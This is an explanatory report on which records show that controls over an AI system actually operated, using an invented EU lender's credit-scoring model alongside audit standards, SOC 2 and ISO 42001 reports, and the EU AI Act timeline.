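# Audit Artifacts as Evidence of AI Controls

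## What is an AI control, and who audits it?

A control is a step or mechanism meant to prevent, detect or correct a specific failure. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) usually have controls such as testing a model before release, having a named person approve it, and monitoring it once it is running. Auditors rarely see a control being carried out, so they judge it from records such as test reports, approvals, logs and minutes. An audit artifact is any document, file or data that an auditor can examine as evidence about a control.

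The definition requires a control to be specific so that someone can identify occasions when it should have operated but did not. For example, a rule that staff must review certain loan applications before anyone refuses them is a control, because an auditor can look for refused applications that nobody reviewed. A commitment to treat customers fairly is too general to qualify, since nobody could identify a particular occasion when it failed to operate.

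### Three controls at an invented lender

Three controls at a hypothetical consumer lender in the European Union will serve as examples throughout. The lender has built a credit-scoring model for its own use, which estimates from a loan application how likely the applicant is to default. Each year, the lender handles 60,000 applications and releases four versions of the model.

One control is a test threshold. Before each release, the lender's validation team runs the candidate version on past loans whose outcomes are already known. The version must score at least 0.75 on a measure of how well it ranks borrowers by risk. A score of 0.75 means that if one defaulter and one borrower who repaid are picked at random, the model has a 75% chance of rating the defaulter as the greater risk. Random guessing would have a 50% chance. The score is part of a control because a version that scores below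 0.75 cannot be released. If a developer could release it anyway, the score would only be a measurement.

The lender also requires a named risk officer to approve each version before release, and the release software should block any version without that approval. The officer can consider problems that a threshold doesn't account for, such as test loans that all date from before the lender began lending to the self-employed. Requiring approval can prevent a bad release only if the officer has the authority to refuse and knows enough to recognize when refusal is right.

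Human review, by contrast, begins after the model is in use. The model flags an application when the score is close to the cut-off or some of the applicant's data are missing. Staff must review every flagged application before the lender answers the applicant. The review catches the model's errors in individual applications but does not change the model.

These controls operate at very different rates. In a year the risk officer should make four approvals, and an auditor can read all four. If the model flags one application in ten, staff should carry out 6,000 reviews, and the auditor will need to test a sample or use software. Auditors use the term "population" for every occasion on which a control should have operated, which here means the four releases or the 6,000 flagged applications.

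### Policies and records

Policies and records are both audit artifacts. A policy sets out what should happen, while a record is created when something happens. The lender's release procedure, which requires the risk officer's approval, is a policy. The entry the officer made at 10:42 on 14 March, approving one particular version of the model, is a record. The policy helps an auditor judge whether the control would work if competent people followed it (its design effectiveness), and the record helps the auditor judge whether it worked in practice (its operating effectiveness).

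Policies and records are easy to confuse, partly because they can look alike. A blank review form is policy, but it becomes a record once someone fills it in for an applicant. Minutes of the meeting where the board adopted the release procedure are a record of that decision, but they don't show whether anyone followed the procedure afterwards. Some artifacts fit neither class well. For example, a copy of the release software's settings shows that the block on unapproved versions was switched on when someone made the copy. This is stronger evidence than a policy, but much weaker than a year's records of refused and accepted releases.

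Policies are also much easier to produce, and more common. Klokner (2026) writes in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations that use AI have a policy for it, but far fewer test whether the policy works. Professional guidance still often starts with policy. *How IA should approach providing assurance over AI*, from the English chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, advises internal auditors to begin with governance by asking who owns AI risk, who is responsible for oversight, and how much risk the organisation accepts. That is a reasonable place to begin, since an approval means little if nobody gave the approver authority. But the answers are mostly in strategies and role descriptions, and an auditor who stops there has not examined any releases. Accounting Today's *Internal audit's role in guiding AI responsibly* goes further, with a governance review that looks for gaps between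 policy and practice, followed by tests of the controls themselves.

### The stages of an AI system's life

Controls attach to particular moments in a system's life. Frameworks divide that life up in different ways; the division here has seven stages.

| Stage | What happens at the lender | An example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Managers decide what the model is for and whom it could harm | No development without an agreed purpose |
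| Data | Staff collect and clean past loan records | A check for missing or duplicated loans |
| Development | Developers train candidate versions | A second developer reviews each change to the code |
| Evaluation before release | The validation team tests a candidate | The 0.75 threshold |
| Release | The lender puts a version into use | The risk officer's approval |
| Operation | The model scores live applications | Staff review of flagged applications |
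| Change or retirement | The lender alters, replaces or withdraws the model | No altered version goes live without a new test and approval |

A retrained model goes through evaluation and release again. A common reason models skip these stages is that somebody thinks the change is too small to need them.

Not every organisation sees all seven stages. Gartner's *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can’t See* (2026) distinguishes between AI that an organisation builds and runs itself, customised vendor AI, and publicly available tools. With vendor AI, the customer has limited visibility into the underlying model, and a vendor update can change the model's behaviour unexpectedly. If the lender had bought its model, another company would have carried out the development stage, and the lender's auditors would depend on whatever records that company chose or was obliged to share.

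An auditor also needs to know which systems exist. Gartner recommends starting from an up-to-date inventory of the organisation's AI, and says internal auditors should check whether it is complete, because another department often maintains it. If the lender's marketing team has a second scoring model that nobody listed, an auditor will not discover it by reviewing the first model's approval records, even if those records are perfect.

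### Who audits, and for whom

At least five kinds of people might examine the lender's records. They differ most in who receives their findings.

Internal auditors work for the organisation but are separate from the teams they examine. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit. Most reported functionally to an audit committee or board, which oversees their work. For administrative matters such as day-to-day management, those in listed and privately held companies mostly reported to the chief financial officer. This arrangement only partly protects auditors' independence. Funding is also a constraint, with 30% of these audit heads calling it insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier.

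Certification bodies are companies that check an organisation against a published standard. The main standard for AI is the international ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The client pays the certification body and receives its report, while outsiders generally see only the certificate. The certificate applies to the management system, not to any individual model. EU law adds a related type of assessor, the notified body, which a member state authorises to assess certain regulated products and AI systems. The lender would not need one, because the EU's AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do the assessment themselves.

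When an accountancy firm audits the lender's accounts, it reports to the lender's shareholders and examines the model only as far as it affects the accounts, for instance through the provision for bad loans. The lender can also hire a firm to examine its AI controls separately, in which case their contract determines who may read the report.

Regulators don't need a company's invitation to audit it. They act under public law, can demand records, and answer to governments, legislatures and courts instead of to the company. For a credit model at a regulated lender, the authority under the AI Act will normally be the national financial supervisor. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of this year's amendments, the European Commission's AI Office exclusively supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and AI systems within the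 largest online platforms and search engines.

Outside evaluators are research groups and specialist firms that test AI models, mainly those of the large developers. They usually report to the developer first, then publish what their agreement allows. Some AI companies have recently let them work inside the company. Their expertise is in assessing what a model can do and how it behaves, which is a different skill from tracing 6,000 loan reviews.

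### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountancy firms offer two levels of assurance, and the difference is easy to miss in the finished report. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then state that, in their opinion, the control operated effectively throughout the year. For limited assurance, they do less work, often mainly asking questions and comparing figures, and state only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the control failed.

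Suppose the lender wants assurance about its human reviews. A firm giving reasonable assurance would draw a sample from the 6,000 flagged applications and trace each one to its review, checking who did it and whether it came before the lender's answer. A firm giving limited assurance might interview the head of the review team and compare the number of flags and reviews each month. That firm would be reassured if the totals matched, even if staff had reviewed half the applications after the refusals went out. Reasonable assurance is still not certainty, since a sample can miss problems and a record can be false.

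The other kinds of auditor often use neither term. An internal auditor may give a rating, a certification body may issue a certificate, a regulator may find a breach, and an outside evaluator may report test results. "Independently audited" could describe any of these, so a reader has to ask what kind of audit it was, which control the auditor examined, and what period the audit covered.

### Which rules make the records compulsory

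Much of this record-keeping is voluntary or required only by contract. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, binds only organisations that choose it or whose customers insist on it. In the EU, however, the General Data Protection Regulation already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it, and to assess the impact in advance when their use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk.

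The AI Act will require much more of systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that can deny people a loan. The Act requires risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight for such a system. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The lender counts as both because it built its model for its own use.

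These duties are not yet in force. They were due on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists, the lender's model among them;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

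Despite the delay, the duties on risk management, documentation and assessment remain, and organisations need considerable time to prepare for them, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out. Orrick explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender's model is in service before the 2027 date, its change records will help an auditor determine whether the requirements apply.

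Auditors also lack agreed criteria for most of these duties. An organisation that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

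### How much auditing of AI takes place

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. The figure covers only what is planned, and a planned assessment might be anything from a thorough test of release approvals to a brief review of the AI policy. Auditors' use of AI in their own work is a separate matter. In a May 2026 poll of 161 audit heads by Gartner (2026), 93% reported some use of this kind.

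The Chartered IIA's *Risk in Focus 2026/27*, a survey of 797 audit heads and senior internal auditors in the UK and Europe, is more informative about depth. It asked respondents to compare 16 risks, one of which combined digital disruption, new technologies and AI. About half put this category among their organisation's top risks, and about a third put it among the areas that took most of internal audit's time. The category ranked second for severity, twelfth for how adequately internal audit covered it, and last for the maturity of the organisation's own risk management, with an average of 2.87 on a scale from 1 to 5. Because the category is wider than AI, these figures don't show how many internal audit functions audit AI controls, and they probably overstate the attention that AI alone receives.

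Respondents did rank this risk first for planned increases in coverage, but they may lack the skills to audit it. Gartner found that 83% of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for 2026, but only 34% felt confident of addressing it. In Optro's *Focus on the Future 2026*, a 2025 survey of 213 internal audit leaders, fewer than 30% felt confident auditing AI-related risks. The audit-software company that commissioned the survey has an interest in that result, but the figure is close to Gartner's.

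## When does a record show that a control operated and did not merely exist?

Accountants had mostly answered this question before anyone audited AI. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* covers how auditors test the controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. The standard's definitions work just as well for a lender's approval of a credit model.

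### Design and operation

An auditor tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or detect the errors it targets if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. Testing its operation means checking whether the control is working as designed and whether the person who performs it has that authority and competence.

A control can be deficient in design or in operation without being deficient in both. If the lender's procedure allowed the risk officer to approve a version up to a week after release, the design would be deficient, because even a very careful officer could not prevent a bad release. The actual procedure requires approval before release, so its design is sound. But if a junior colleague with no authority to approve had signed for the August version while the officer was on holiday, the control would have failed in operation. This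 would be true even if the colleague's judgement was right, because AS 2201 treats a lack of authority as a deficiency in its own right.

Good results don't prove that a control operated. If few of the lender's borrowers defaulted this year, the reason may be good developers or a strong economy rather than the approvals. Similarly, under PCAOB rules, an auditor who finds no errors in a company's accounts cannot infer that the controls were effective, and must test them directly. A clean outcome can only help the auditor decide how much testing to do.

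### Four kinds of test

AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence each ordinarily produces, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. An auditor testing the lender's human reviews could ask the head of the team whether staff review every flagged application, watch a reviewer work, or read completed reviews. To reperform the control, the auditor would independently review an application that staff had already reviewed and compare the two results.

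Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. Even honest managers can be wrong, since they tend to describe a procedure as they wrote it rather than as staff carry it out. Observation is better, but *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, points out that it covers only the moment when the auditor is there and that people may work differently when watched. Documents can cover the whole year, but the record of a completed review shows only what the reviewer decided. The auditor has to reperform the review to find out whether the decision was right. For example, if the reviewer wrote that an applicant's payslips supported the stated income, the auditor can add up the payslips.

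A published audit of ANS Group, a British hosting company, shows how much the choice of test matters. ANS requires its employees to acknowledge the staff handbook and code of conduct every year. In ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), a report on the company's security controls, the audit firm A-LIGN tested this requirement in three ways. The auditors asked the head of compliance about it and read the handbook, and noted no exceptions in either test. They then looked for signed acknowledgements from a sample of 25 current employees and found none. If they had stopped after the first two tests, they would have reported no exceptions for a control that had not operated for anyone in the sample. ANS's management responded that gaps often occur because of sickness and maternity leave, which might explain a few of the 25 cases but is unlikely to explain all of them.

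A walkthrough usually gives auditors enough evidence about a control's design. They follow one case, such as a loan application, from start to finish, questioning staff and looking at the documents they use. If the control carries little risk, a walkthrough is occasionally enough to show that it operated too. The PCAOB expects more evidence as the risk rises, and lists complexity, dependence on judgement and recent changes of staff among the factors to consider. The risk officer's approval depends heavily on judgement, so it needs more than a walkthrough.

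The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. One version that went live without approval shows that the lender's block on unapproved versions failed at least once. One approved version says very little about the other three. (An occasional deviation doesn't necessarily make a control ineffective, and auditors decide in advance how many they can tolerate.)

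### More evidence and better evidence

AS 1105 distinguishes the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (appropriateness). More evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. For example, two hundred emails from team leaders confirming that reviews take place are still evidence from inquiry alone.

The quality of evidence has two parts, relevance and reliability. Relevance depends on whether the auditor's procedure tests the control directly, when the auditor performs the procedure, and whether the information is detailed enough. The reviewers' training certificates are relevant to their competence, but they don't help show that anyone reviewed the flagged applications in May.

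The reliability of evidence depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Originals are more reliable than copies, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. An approval record that the auditor exports from the release software is therefore better evidence than a screenshot from the development team. But the export is still the lender's own data, so the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.

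Evidence can be reliable without being relevant to whether a control operated. A digitally signed copy of the release procedure, taken directly from the lender's archive, could be excellent evidence of what the procedure required, but it would not show that anyone followed it.

When two records disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to resolve the conflict and consider what else it affects. For example, the approval may be timestamped 10:42 while the server log shows the same version already scoring applicants at 9:15. One of the clocks may be wrong, or the officer may have approved a version that was already live. Collecting more approvals would not show which explanation is correct.

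### ISO stages and SOC report types

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, covers design and operation in separate stages. Sigman (2025), an auditor at the certification firm Schellman, describes both stages in *ISO 42001*. In stage 1, which typically takes one or two days, auditors assess whether the organisation is ready for the full audit, looking mainly at the design of its management system, including policies and documentation. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks because auditors must interview staff, observe processes and collect evidence that the system works in practice.

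A company that announces it has "completed stage 1" has mostly shown auditors its documents, and it gets its certificate only after stage 2. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the second and third years. These audits re-examine whether controls operate, but only for a sample of the standard's 38 controls.

ANS published a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accountancy firm examines a service company's controls against the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria include no specific requirements for AI governance, although Sigman notes that a company can add AI controls to the examination.

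A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly 12 months but anywhere from six to 18, according to Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*. A Type 2 report must also describe the auditor's tests and their results (Blanco-Best, 2022). Unlike an ISO applicant, a company can stop at Type 1. There can be good reasons for this, such as a recent merger that changed all the controls, but Wolf & Company advises readers to ask for the reason. According to the PCAOB, a supplier's report without tests of controls gives an auditor no evidence that the controls operated effectively.

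The period covered matters as well as the type. An auditor under AS 2201 gives an opinion as of one date, the company's year-end, and may rely on evidence from less than the full year. If the lender had switched on its release block in October, an opinion as of 31 December could rely on the block alone, provided it had run for long enough to test. A claim about the whole year would also have to cover the nine months before October.

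Even a Type 2 report can contain tests that show only that a rule exists. In OneTrust (2025), Schellman's report on a company that sells privacy and AI governance software, one control is that staff who violate the code of conduct are subject to disciplinary action. The auditors tested it by reading the employee handbook, and noted no exceptions. To test whether it operated, they would have needed disciplinary files, or evidence that nobody had broken the code. They tested security training for new employees much more thoroughly. They checked the records of 25 people and found that one had not completed it on joining, which management traced to a lapse in enrolment. A reader who wants to know whether a control operated should therefore look at how the auditors tested it, and not only at their overall opinion. In the ANS Group report, A-LIGN still concluded that the controls had operated effectively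 "in all material respects". That is defensible, since the opinion concerns ANS's security commitments as a whole and signing a handbook is a minor part of them, but a customer who read only the opinion would not learn about the 25 missing acknowledgements.

### What a convincing record contains

The definition of operating effectiveness largely determines what a record has to contain. To judge whether a control operated as designed, an auditor must know when somebody carried it out, on what, against which criterion, and with what result. To judge authority and competence, the auditor must know who that person was and what authority they had at the time. The auditor also needs to know what happened next, because the control did not work if the approval or refusal had no effect on the release.

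The lender has three artifacts about the approval of new versions: the policy, a blank approval form, and the form the risk officer completed in March.

| Feature | Approval policy | Blank form | Completed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Names a role, the risk officer | Space for a name | The officer's name, from a personal login |
| With what authority | Gives the role power to approve or refuse | Nothing | A link to the officer's appointment, in force that day |
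| When | "Before release" | Space for a date | 14 March, 10:42, from the system clock |
| On which version | "Each version" | Space for an identifier | The identifier of one exact model file |
| Against what criterion | A score of at least 0.75 and no unresolved concerns | The same wording, pre-printed | The wording in force that day, with the test report attached |
| With what result | Nothing | Boxes for "approve" and "refuse" | Approved, with a score of 0.78 |
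| What followed | Unapproved versions must not go live | Nothing | A release entry for the same identifier at 16:00 |

The policy and the blank form are evidence of the control's design. The form can also reveal a design fault. For example, if it had a box for "approve" but none for "refuse", an auditor would have reason to doubt that refusal was a real option. Only the completed approval is evidence that the control operated, and it covers just one of the four releases.

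Of the seven features, the version is probably the easiest to get wrong. An entry that reads "credit model approved, March" is ambiguous if the validation team tested two candidates that month. A version identifier removes the ambiguity. It is often a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model file, so that even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. The auditor can compute the hash of the model in use and compare it with the one on the approval.

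One document will rarely contain all the evidence. The officer's appointment may be in a personnel file, the score in a test report, and the time of release in a server log. This is not a problem if the records share an identifier that lets the auditor connect them. The officer's competence is harder to document. A job title and qualifications help, but the auditor may learn more by asking the officer to explain why the March version was acceptable.

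### Controls with no occasion to act, or no trace

If the lender has a procedure for withdrawing the model within an hour when it starts refusing nearly everyone, but that never happened during the audited year, there is no record of the procedure operating. Strike Graph's *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from a compliance software company, explains that auditors may then report that they were unable to test the control. This is different from reporting that the control failed, and the auditors in the OneTrust report also distinguish non-occurrence from a deficiency in operation.

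The claim that nothing happened also needs evidence, so the lender's auditor should check the incident list and the model's daily refusal rates. If the model refused 95% of applicants one Saturday in June and nobody withdrew it, the control was needed and failed. A record of staff withdrawing the model in a drill shows that they could do it that day. This is better evidence than the procedure alone, though staff who expect a drill may react faster than they would in a real incident.

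Other controls operate but leave no documents. The PCAOB gives management's philosophy and operating style as an example. At the lender, an example might be the developers' habit of talking through a risky change before making it. In smaller or less formal organisations, auditors can combine inquiry with observation, informal documents such as messages, or reperformance. This may be enough to show how the developers work now, but it is weak evidence of what they did last March. If the lender wants to rely on the habit for a whole year, it would be better for the developers to write down each discussion.

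A missing record can mean different things. At ANS, signing the acknowledgement was the control, so without a signature the control had not operated. At the lender, a missing review form could mean that nobody reviewed the application, or that somebody did and skipped the paperwork. The auditor can't count the application as reviewed without other evidence, but could check whether anyone opened the applicant's file before the lender sent its answer.

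### Automated controls

Software such as the lender's release block isn't subject to human lapses like fatigue or forgetfulness, so the PCAOB allows a shortcut called benchmarking. The auditor tests the automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor can conclude that the control still works by verifying that nobody has changed it, as long as the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and auditors keep testing them. The auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

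To test a block on releasing unapproved model versions, the auditor could try to release one in a copy of the system. For the rest of the year, the evidence would be the software's change history, which should show that nobody altered the block or switched it off. The auditor would also need to examine the list of approved versions, because if a developer can add to it, the block can work as designed and still let the wrong model through. The change history is useful only if nobody could edit it undetected, which is one reason some organisations keep tamper-evident logs.

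Benchmarking works less well when the automated control is an AI model. The credit model flags applications for human review, but the lender replaces it four times a year, so a test of the January version is a poor guide to the April version. *Responsible AI*, the accountancy firm PwC's guide to audits of companies that use AI, also notes that many AI systems give probabilistic outputs. If the release software blocks one unapproved version, it should block the next, but an AI filter that catches a harmful request may miss the same request a minute later, so the auditor needs many trials and an error rate.

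### Controls that always say yes

Suppose a risk officer approved all four versions of an AI system this year. This could mean that all four were good, or that the officer approves everything. If one version in ten should be refused, a careful officer who catches every bad version would approve all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while an officer who approves everything unread would always approve all four. The four approvals therefore barely help an auditor tell which kind of officer this is.

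A large number of reviewed cases is more informative. If the model is wrong about 1% of flagged applications, careful reviewers should overturn about 60 of its 6,000 results in a year. If they overturned none, luck would be an implausible explanation. Either the model is far more accurate on doubtful cases than expected, or the reviewers aren't actually checking its results.

For approvals, the auditor has to check more than the signature. In the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), the regulator's staff warn that checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. They want auditors to find out what steps the reviewer took, whether the reviewer investigated anything unusual, and whether anyone corrected the problems. Their example is a company with four branches, where each branch's controller compares monthly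 expenses with the forecast and the previous year, then discusses the large differences with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats the comparison with the same figures and checks whether the same differences stand out. The auditor also attends some of the meetings or reads summaries of them.

At the lender, the auditor could read the validation report that the officer received in March and list what the officer should have questioned, such as the absence of self-employed borrowers from the test loans. If the officer raised the same point in the notes and recorded the developers' answer, the approval is good evidence that the control operated, even though the officer said yes.

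A genuine refusal on record shows that the officer does not approve everything, which approvals alone cannot show. If the release records also show that the refused version stayed out of use, the officer had real authority on that occasion. But if they show that the same version went live two days later on a director's instructions, the refusal is evidence that the control failed.

One refusal doesn't show that the officer catches most bad versions, and a company could stage a refusal by submitting a version that nobody wanted to release. A strict officer may go a year without refusing anything because developers who expect a refusal withdraw weak versions before asking for approval. In that case, the auditor should find failed or abandoned versions in the test records.

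### The objection that AI lacks settled criteria

This approach comes from financial audit, and someone could fairly object that AI governance isn't ready for it. Under AS 2201, the auditor uses the same "suitable, recognized control framework" that management uses. AI often has no equivalent. Most of the EU's harmonised standards for high-risk systems are unfinished, and PwC acknowledges a lack of clear standards. PwC also says a fixed accuracy threshold may not be feasible when a company uses generative AI to write narrative disclosures or summarise its financial performance. If nobody agrees on what a good approval requires, proof that an approval took place may be of little use.

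The objection that there are no generally accepted standards applies most strongly to conclusions about design. An auditor has no such standard to cite for the claim that 0.75 is a suitable threshold for a credit model and that 0.70 would be too low. But the auditor can still use the lender's records to check whether the lender applied its own threshold to the version it released, and whether it did so before the release.

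Financial audit didn't start with settled criteria either. According to the CFA Institute (2014), a professional body for investment analysts, US federal law has required listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls since the 1970s, and the requirement for auditors of large companies to give an opinion on them came later. Even with a recognised framework, some auditors didn't collect enough evidence. The PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) lists insufficient testing of the design and operation of management's review controls among the most pervasive deficiencies. The law firm Davis Polk reports that in the early 2010s, about 15% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected each year lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions on internal controls, and another 16% had other deficiencies.

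The reply is limited because a company can set itself an easy test. If the lender lowered its threshold to 0.55, barely better than guessing, its records could be flawless even though its model was nearly useless. An auditor who reports that the control operated effectively should therefore state the threshold and who chose it. Vague criteria are worse because they make it impossible to judge even whether the control operated. If a rule requires models to be "acceptably fair", nobody can tell from a record whether an officer applied it correctly. But a criterion doesn't have to be a number. For AI-written text, PwC expects auditors to look at how staff construct prompts and how they review and approve the output. A rule that a second person must check every figure in a summary against the accounts before publication is specific enough to audit, even if nobody can say how accurate the summaries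 ought to be.

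## Which record matters most at each stage of an AI system's life?

The most useful record depends on the control, so the table starts from the lender's controls at the seven stages and gives one main record for each. The main record is the one without which it would be hardest to show that the control operated, though an auditor would normally want others too.

| Stage | Control | Main record | What in it shows operation | How it commonly falls short |
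|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | No development without an agreed purpose | Impact assessment | A decision to allow, change or stop the project, dated before development | Somebody wrote it after the developers had built the model |
| Data | A check for missing or duplicated loans | Filtering log | How many loans each rule removed, and the identifier of the resulting dataset | Developers trained the model on a different version of the dataset |
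| Development | A second developer reviews each change to the code | Change log for the training code | Approval by someone other than the author, before the change took effect | Developers trained the model with code that never entered the log |
| Evaluation before release | The 0.75 threshold | Test report | The score, the threshold and the model's version identifier | The result belongs to an earlier version |
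| Release | The risk officer's approval | Release sign-off | The officer's decision on one exact version, before it went live | It refers to "the credit model" without a version |
| Operation | Staff review of flagged applications | Review log | The reviewer, time and decision for every flag | It lists only completed reviews, so missed ones are invisible |
| Change or retirement | No altered version goes live without a new test and approval | Change request, or withdrawal record | A new test and approval, or the time the old version stopped scoring | Somebody thought the change too small to need a request |

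At the planning stage, an impact assessment is more useful to an auditor than a risk register, which is a running list of the organisation's risks with a rating for each. An impact assessment concerns one system and the people it could affect, and it can end in a decision about whether to go ahead, which is what the control requires. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a register for a developer of the most capable AI models, and the "last assessed" column is blank for three of its five risks. Even a complete register would show only that somebody rated the risks. The register becomes more useful after release, if staff keep it up to date.

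For evaluation, the test report is a more direct record of what happened than the model card, a short summary of a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that people often compile such summaries by hand from internal notes and dashboards.

The server's deployment log is better evidence of what went live and when than a sign-off is. However, an unapproved release would leave the same entry, so the log can't show that the release was approved. Incident reports have a similar weakness as evidence about the human reviews, because they cover only the errors that somebody noticed. A year without reports could mean that the reviewers were careful or that nobody was checking.

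### From audit stages to control tests

The practice of tying particular documents to stages of an AI audit goes back to Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Their framework for internal audits, SMACTR, takes its name from its five stages:

- Scoping produces an ethical review of the proposed use and a social impact assessment.
- Mapping produces a list of the people involved and notes from interviews with them.
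- Artifact collection produces a checklist of the documents that should exist, along with model cards and descriptions of the data.
- Testing produces the results of attempts to make the system fail, and a chart of the risks.
- Reflection produces a plan for reducing the risks and a design history file, which gathers the records of how the team developed the system.

The design history file comes from the medical device industry, where US law requires manufacturers to keep evidence that they followed their design procedures.

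These are stages of an audit, not of the system's life. The audit takes place before launch and mainly examines whether a product meets the company's declared ethical principles. If documents are missing, the auditors can sometimes write them or require the product team to do so. Documents written during the audit may well expose a risk in time to fix it, but they are poor evidence that a control operated. A data description written in June doesn't show that anyone checked the data in January, and auditors who wrote it would be relying on their own work.

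Later schemes put more weight on creating evidence as the work happens. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the work of AI agents that write software, notes that nobody can reconstruct for an audit what the organisation never recorded. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws the same lesson from aviation, where manufacturers produce the evidence for certification as they build. It recommends that AI governance documents specify what evidence will demonstrate compliance and how much is enough. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) lists the artifacts needed to show that each control works, and an assessor rates the control as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The rating's reliability depends on the assessor's tests, since a folder can contain every listed artifact without showing that the control operates.

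In a table they call illustrative, Gomez and colleagues group 13 kinds of evidence into five phases of an AI system's life and pair each kind with a test.

| Phase | Evidence | One of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and strategy | Safety framework, board and risk committee minutes, statement of acceptable risk | Find decisions that the framework halted or materially changed |
| Data governance | Data lineage records, privacy impact assessments, filtering logs | Trace a worrying output back to its source in the data |
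| Model development | Unreleased model weights, change logs, bias test reports | Check that the model evaluated for safety is the model deployed |
| Evaluation before deployment | Full reports of attempts to make the model misbehave, tests for dangerous capabilities | Check that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do |
| Monitoring after deployment | Activity and security logs, incident reports | Check that incidents led to changes in the model, controls or policy |

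The table has no phase for release or retirement, although one governance test checks whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. The lender, which has four releases a year, would need to add both phases.

The test of the safety framework checks whether approval is automatic. The auditor looks for a documented case in which the framework stopped or materially changed a decision, and compares the original proposal with what the company did. Finding no such case is inconclusive, because perhaps no model came near the limits. The auditor can narrow this down with another test in the table, which compares actual deployment decisions with the company's numerical limits. If a model exceeded a limit and was deployed unchanged, the framework failed.

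To check that the evaluated model is the deployed one, the auditor compares the hash in the evaluators' report with the hash of the file on the live servers. The auditor should compute the second hash rather than take it from the release form, where somebody may have copied it from the report. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, since engineers often compress a model before deployment to make it cheaper to run, which changes the file. But the compressed model may behave differently, so the company should have tested it too.

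An AI system's behaviour can change even when its model file stays the same. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) defines a system's configuration as its code, data snapshot, feature definitions (how the model's inputs are calculated), model weights, prompts and computing environment, and treats behaviour as a result of them all. If the lender's developers redefined "income" from pay before tax to pay after tax, the model file would keep its hash, but most applicants' scores would change. The identifier on a test report should therefore cover the whole configuration.

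The auditor traces a worrying output back through the data pipeline to the material it may have come from, then checks whether a filter should have removed that material. Suppose the credit model gives applicants from one town unusually high risk scores. The auditor might find that the training data lists hundreds of defaults from that town twice, an error the duplicate check should have caught. Such tracing is feasible for loans with account numbers but much harder for a large language model, which learns from so many documents that an auditor can rarely attribute an output to one of them. The auditor may be able to show that harmful text got past the filter, but not that it caused the output.

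### Data records

A lineage record shows where a dataset came from and what the organisation did to it at each step. A filtering log covers one of those steps in detail. Software produces both as it runs. A datasheet, which a person writes, describes how the data was collected, whom it covers and what it is suitable for.

The lender's filtering log starts with 310,000 past loans. One rule removes 4,200 duplicates, another removes 1,900 loans with no recorded outcome, and 303,900 remain. If the record of the training run lists 305,000 loans, the developers trained the model on a different dataset. The auditor can also repeat the check by searching the final dataset for duplicates. A check is also worth repeating when the log shows that its rule removed nothing, because the data may have been clean or the rule may have been broken.

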